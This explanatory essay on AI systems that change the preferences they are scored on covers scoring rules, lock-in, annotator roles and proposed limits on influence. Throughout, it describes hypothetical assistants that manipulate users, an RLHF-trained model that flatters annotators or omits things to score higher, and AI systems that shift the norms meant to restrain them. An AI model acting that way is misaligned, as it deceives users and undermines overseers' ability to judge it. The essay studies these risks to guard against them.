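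Scoring by Ines's initial taste protects her here, but the assistant would also keep serving that taste after she had outgrown it. Suppose she has to fly to a funeral and finds that airports no longer bother her. The assistant would keep booking train trips that she now scores 2, although she would score a flight 8. If it needed her approval for each booking, it could even raise its score by talking her back into disliking airports. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of result lock-in. Asking people again from time to time doesn't reliably prevent it, because someone the system has influenced may confirm the preference it gave them.

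Serving a person's initial preference can also mean changing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant scored on how well it fulfilled his initial ambition would do best by making him a poet and keeping him one, however unhappy he became.

Scoring by the final taste does not penalize persuasion. Even if Ines had scored the week of persuasion −100 at the time, the total would still be 8, because only her later opinion counts. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of applying RLHF to language models resembles this, since annotators judge a reply after reading it. A reply can therefore score higher by persuading the annotator that it is good, for instance through flattery or by leaving something out.

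Persuading Ines can still raise the assistant's total if each moment is scored by the taste she has at that moment, which may seem the fairest method. This method counts her annoyance during the week of persuasion. If she had scored that week −4, the total for one trip would be only 4, and the assistant would book the train. But with two trips to plan, persuasion would give a total of 12 points, compared with 10 for taking the train. Each flight gains 3 points over a train trip, so even a week she scored −30 would be outweighed by the eleventh trip. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an irreversible change of preference raises the average score a system can earn, a long enough planning period will make the change worthwhile. They say that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time work in roughly this way.

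Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, because some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and makes the user trust the site less later, but a system that plans one step ahead doesn't factor in the later loss. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning periods.

### Bob and Diana

Two examples from Carroll and colleagues suggest that no single one of these scoring rules is the right one. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. At first he scores seeing them −100 and being left alone 10, but as a believer he would score seeing them 100. Over three rounds, moment-by-moment scoring gives 100 points for converting him (−100 + 100 + 100) and 30 for leaving him alone.

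In the other, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so any rule based only on the scores has to treat them alike, even though most people would want the system to leave Bob alone and many would want it to nudge Diana.

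The scores leave out how each person changes. Bob would come to believe false things, while Diana would find out how she feels after exercise. Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete model would include whatever distinguishes these cases, but they doubt that anyone could list it all and get people to express it in rewards. Their doubt seems right for a system that talks to millions of people about everything, but less so for a personal trainer.

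They compare eight scoring rules. One scores the system by the preferences the person would have developed without it, which means forgoing the system's help in developing better ones. Their most cautious proposal allows only behavior that is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. If more than one option passes, the system must not choose an option when another passing option is better by some of those sets of preferences and at least as good by the rest.

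If doing nothing means Ines stays home, this proposal correctly has the assistant book the train. The train is better than nothing by both tastes (5 and 2), and the week of persuasion followed by a flight is worse by her old one (−4). But suppose that Ines, once converted to flying, would rather stay home than spend a day on a slow train, and scored the train −1. The train would then fail too, and the assistant couldn't book anything. It would have to rule out the trip she wants today because of a taste she doesn't have and might only ever get from the assistant. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is often this restrictive.

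### Before there is a preference

All these rules assume the person has some scoring rule before the system acts. That is reasonable for Ines, but Owen had no preference between trains and planes until the conference organizer asked him. Suppose his assistant asks whether he would like to work on the way. He thinks of his slides and chooses the train. If it had asked whether he would like to be home for dinner, he would have chosen the plane.

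Carroll and colleagues measure a system's influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. If the assistant had done nothing, Owen would have had no preference, so by this measure either question influences him. An assistant that avoided all influence couldn't ask either question, so it would have no preference of his to serve.

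They informally define a reward function as what the best available learning method would report about how the person would currently judge things. This gives Owen a reward function from the start, but the difficulty remains because which one he has depends on the question the method uses. Suppose 80% of people in Owen's position choose the train after the question about working, and 40% after the question about dinner. The choice of question changes the result by 40 percentage points, but neither figure is the share who preferred the train before anyone asked. Leaving some people unasked wouldn't reveal that share either, because they would have no preference to count.

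Constitutive influence raises a further problem even when a person already has a preference. A chatbot might help Marta see her wish to stay in town as hiding, and this understanding might be part of her new wish. A chatbot that kept quiet wouldn't have served the new wish better, because Marta wouldn't have had it. We can represent the change in the model as a move from one θ to another, but we can't treat silence as the neutral way to find out what she wanted.

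However, people who lack a preference usually have something to build it from. Before anyone asked, Owen already wanted to finish his slides and liked being home for dinner. The assistant could look for a train that gets him home by seven, or ask both questions and let him weigh the answers. His preference would still be new, but it would depend less on which question the assistant asked. A better aim than eliminating influence is therefore to keep the system from choosing its influence based on the preference it will produce.

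### Counsel and manipulation

Asking Owen both questions seems like counsel, and the week spent on Ines seems like manipulation. Some AI safety researchers doubt that any principled line separates the two. They argue that people usually call someone manipulated when they trace that person's actions to another person's will instead of their own, which overlooks that a person's own wants also have causes, including hunger, upbringing and last week's conversations. A system that modeled Ines well enough could predict how any sentence it might say to her, true or false, would affect what she wants. On this view, people mostly use "counsel" for influence they welcome and "manipulation" for influence they resent.

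The obvious definitions of manipulation have problems. If manipulation means changing what people would have wanted if the system had said nothing, then telling them a useful fact can count as manipulation. If it means moving them away from what they would conclude after unlimited reflection, that reflection might not lead to any definite conclusion. A rule against large effects would also forbid good advice that changes someone's life. Without a definition, a system with a strong goal and a rule against manipulation might follow the rule while gradually changing what people are willing to call manipulation.

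The point about causes doesn't by itself show manipulation, because a response can have a cause and still depend on reasons. A calculator showing 12 has a physical cause whether someone typed 7 + 5 or the display is stuck, but the answer depends on the sum only in the first case. Similarly, a friend can predict that Ines will take an umbrella if she hears that it's raining, because she responds to reasons, so being predictable doesn't mean she is being manipulated.

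One way to draw the line, then, is to ask whether the influence works through reasons that the person accepts as reasons. In Moran's terms, Ines should be able to reach her new preference by thinking about the trip. A useful test is whether she would still have come to prefer flying if the assistant had told her, "I'm showing you these articles because flights are easier for me to get right." News of a direct flight that saves her six hours would probably pass this test, but a week of handpicked stories about late trains probably would not.

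But every one of those stories might be true, and any adviser has to leave something out. A sincere conspiracy theorist also offers reasons and would happily disclose the motive for offering them, and Bob might accept them all. The test therefore identifies some clear cases of manipulation, but passing it doesn't show that the reasons are good.

Developers could instead limit what the system optimizes. They could score the travel assistant on how well a trip suits the taste Ines already has, not the taste she ends up with. More generally, they could let a system try to change people's minds only in permitted ways, mostly over short periods. For instance, a tutor could aim for a student to understand today's proof, but not for her to become a mathematician.

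Critics reply that a system can't explain anything difficult without trying to change what people believe, and that new beliefs lead to new wants. This is true, but it matters less when a fact changes only a plan. If Ines learns that the station is closed, she will travel another way but still like trains as much as before. The tutor's limit also leaves room for explanation, but it can't prevent side effects, since understanding the proof may be what makes the student want to be a mathematician.

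The remaining reply is that people can judge individual cases without a definition, as courts do when they decide whether a driver was careless. This would probably work tolerably well for a travel assistant. But people have to judge the influence before it happens, because someone a system had brainwashed would approve of the brainwashing afterwards, just as Ines, judging by her final taste, approves of the week of persuasion. Even judgments made in advance could drift over the years if AI systems shape the culture from which people learn to judge. The lack of a sharp line is therefore much more worrying for a powerful system searching for loopholes than for today's travel assistant.

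### Influencing the annotators

Developers influence annotators too, and whether this is a fault depends on which of three roles the annotators have, which Coyne calls extension, evidence and authority. Annotators who serve as an extension stand in for the developers. Those who serve as evidence give answers that help the developers learn a fact or what a community thinks. Those who serve as an authority decide how the system should behave, and the developers have a reason to follow the decision even if they disagree.

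| Role | What the answer should match | Effect of persuading annotators with good arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The developers' judgment | Harmless if it moves annotators closer to the developers |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact | Helpful if the arguments are accurate |
| Evidence about a community | What the community now thinks | Spoils the measurement |
| Authority | Nothing fixed in advance | Part of making the decision |

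Suppose a developer asks 1,000 randomly chosen people whether a chatbot should refuse to take sides on a political question. At first, 30% say yes. After a day of hearing arguments from both sides, 55% do. If the developer wanted to know what the public thinks, the answer is about 30%, because the day of argument made the group less like the public. If the developer had promised to follow the group's decision, the answer is 55%. If the group was only standing in for the developer, the figures matter only as a sign of how much more training the group needs.

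The difference between evidence and authority matters especially for constructed preferences. Many of the 1,000 people may have had no opinion when they arrived. This is a serious problem for a poll, because some of the 30% would then be non-attitudes, but it is much less serious for a decision. We don't expect jurors to have a view before the trial, and we would worry if they did. A group with authority can form its preference during the procedure, just as someone who says "I don't know what I want" may go on to decide, and nobody has to show that the preference was there before.

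Coyne thinks a lone annotator has none of this kind of authority. A group can have some if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed, at least implicitly, to accept its decisions. The group must also be independent, so that the developer can't select or train people to agree with it, or overrule them when they disagree.

Coyne recommends the authority role for some questions with a correct answer, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to discuss it. The winner is a matter of fact, but whether to refuse is a political choice that affects everyone. The question's wording should match the role. "Which best fits company policy?" suits extension, and "Do you think most people would find this offensive?" suits gathering evidence about a community. To signal authority, a developer can ask whether the system should be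 able to produce the reply at all.

Mixing the roles can mislead the public as well as the annotators. Coyne warns that if a company presents its annotators as independent but controls their answers, the annotators may seem partly responsible for any harm, even though nearly all the responsibility still lies with the company.

The three roles are less useful for individual users. A representative group may reasonably decide how travel assistants should treat their customers, but it has no authority to decide that Ines should like flying. The group's answers are also poor evidence of whether she likes it.

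### Limits on how preferences develop

*Constructive Alignment* builds on the model of changing reward functions and proposes that developers make how people's preferences develop a goal, alongside satisfying those preferences. It divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments that are part of a person's identity, and values. It also separates what the system does from how it presents options and asks questions, so developers can choose and study the question the assistant asks Owen.

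The system would try to improve the person's well-being within five limits. It shouldn't

- put the person's short-term wants into lasting conflict with their commitments and values;
- lead them somewhere they would later regret;
- shift their preferences too far or too fast;
- make their factual beliefs less accurate; or
- narrow their future options while it is unsure what they want.

The limit on regret has the same weakness as scoring by the final taste, because the person judges the outcome with the preferences they have at the end. If a week of persuasion succeeded, Ines would not regret flying. The limit on false beliefs would rule out lies about trains but might allow a careful selection of true stories. Protecting Ines would therefore depend mostly on the limit on how far her preferences can shift.

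That limit compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those under some baseline. If Δ(*t*) is the distance between them at time *t*, the system must satisfy

$$\sum_t \Delta(t) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta \ \text{ for every } t$$

where *B* is a total budget for influence and δ is meant to limit its speed. In the invented scores, Ines first puts flying 8 points below the train (−3 against 5) and later 6 points above it (8 against 2), a shift of 14. A δ of 5 would prevent this.

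But the formula doesn't quite work as intended. Δ(*t*) is the whole distance from the baseline, so a δ of 5 would keep Ines within 5 points of it even if she changed gradually over ten years. This means δ limits the size of the change more than its speed. The budget also adds up the distance at every step, so a harmless change of 1 point that lasts twenty steps uses 20 points, while a swing of 14 points that lasts one step uses only 14. And because the formula compares averages, a system equally likely to push Ines 7 points toward flying or 7 points away from it would count as having no influence.

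These faults look fixable, and the paper presents its formulas as a sketch. Choosing the baseline is harder. *Constructive Alignment* allows baselines other than having no system, and suggests a human tutor as the baseline for an educational AI. A similar baseline would help with Owen, since the assistant could ask him as much as a good travel agent would. The paper also points out that a baseline of no intervention can be wrong when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

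However, somebody has to decide what a good travel agent would ask, how much change is too much, and which beliefs are mistaken. *Constructive Alignment* openly leaves these choices to further research and debate. It gives a fuller account of what developers should watch than the usual methods do, but doesn't settle whether the assistant may try to change Ines's mind.

### Agreeing on what a good assistant does

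Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would settle that question by having each AI system meet standards appropriate to its role. They propose that the people the system affects should negotiate those standards. A general-purpose assistant would aim at the ideal of a good assistant, and other systems would have different standards. An assistant would still have to learn what its user wants, but its overall goal would no longer be to satisfy those wants as much as possible.

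Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that admits it is uncertain about the user's preferences. When the options are hard to compare, it helps the user make an informed choice without claiming to know which is best. It lets the user's values change through exploration and reflection but doesn't manipulate them, and it considers other people's interests. They see the interviews that produced values cards as one step in this direction.

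For Ines, the norm could be that an assistant mentions a much better alternative once, explains why it is better, and then books what the customer asks for. This seems about right, and nobody has to decide whether her old or new taste is the true one. Human professionals often rely on such norms. A good estate agent knows, without a theory of changing preferences, that he should show a couple the house they asked to see and tell them about his commission.

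Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest a technical way to remove the assistant's incentive to persuade her. They note that a system that adds up rewards across different instructions has an incentive to talk users into giving it easier ones. They would have it rank outcomes only when the instructions are the same, and treat outcomes under different instructions as incomparable. Applied to tastes, the assistant could rank a good train trip above a bad one while Ines likes trains, and a good flight above a bad one if she came to like flying. It would not rank the 5 points against the 8, so it would neither gain nor lose by changing her taste. It might still change her taste by accident, so it would need a norm against doing so. It is also unclear how to build such a system on a large scale.

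The main difficulty is that a norm against manipulation still depends on a distinction that nobody has defined precisely. Role norms help because people can agree on specific rules, such as mentioning an alternative only once, without agreeing on a definition. But specific rules leave gaps. An assistant that followed the one-mention rule could still choose photographs that make the airport look appealing.

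People would also have to say which norms they want, and their answers could depend on how the questions are worded or form during the discussion. This is less of a problem than it was for Owen, because an agreement is a decision and can be legitimate even if nobody held that view beforehand. But it matters who influences the discussion. If the AI systems that the norms are meant to restrain also explain the options and draft the wording, they could shift the agreement as the assistant shifted Ines's taste. That is a reason to agree on the norms early and to have people who don't work for the developers choose the questions.
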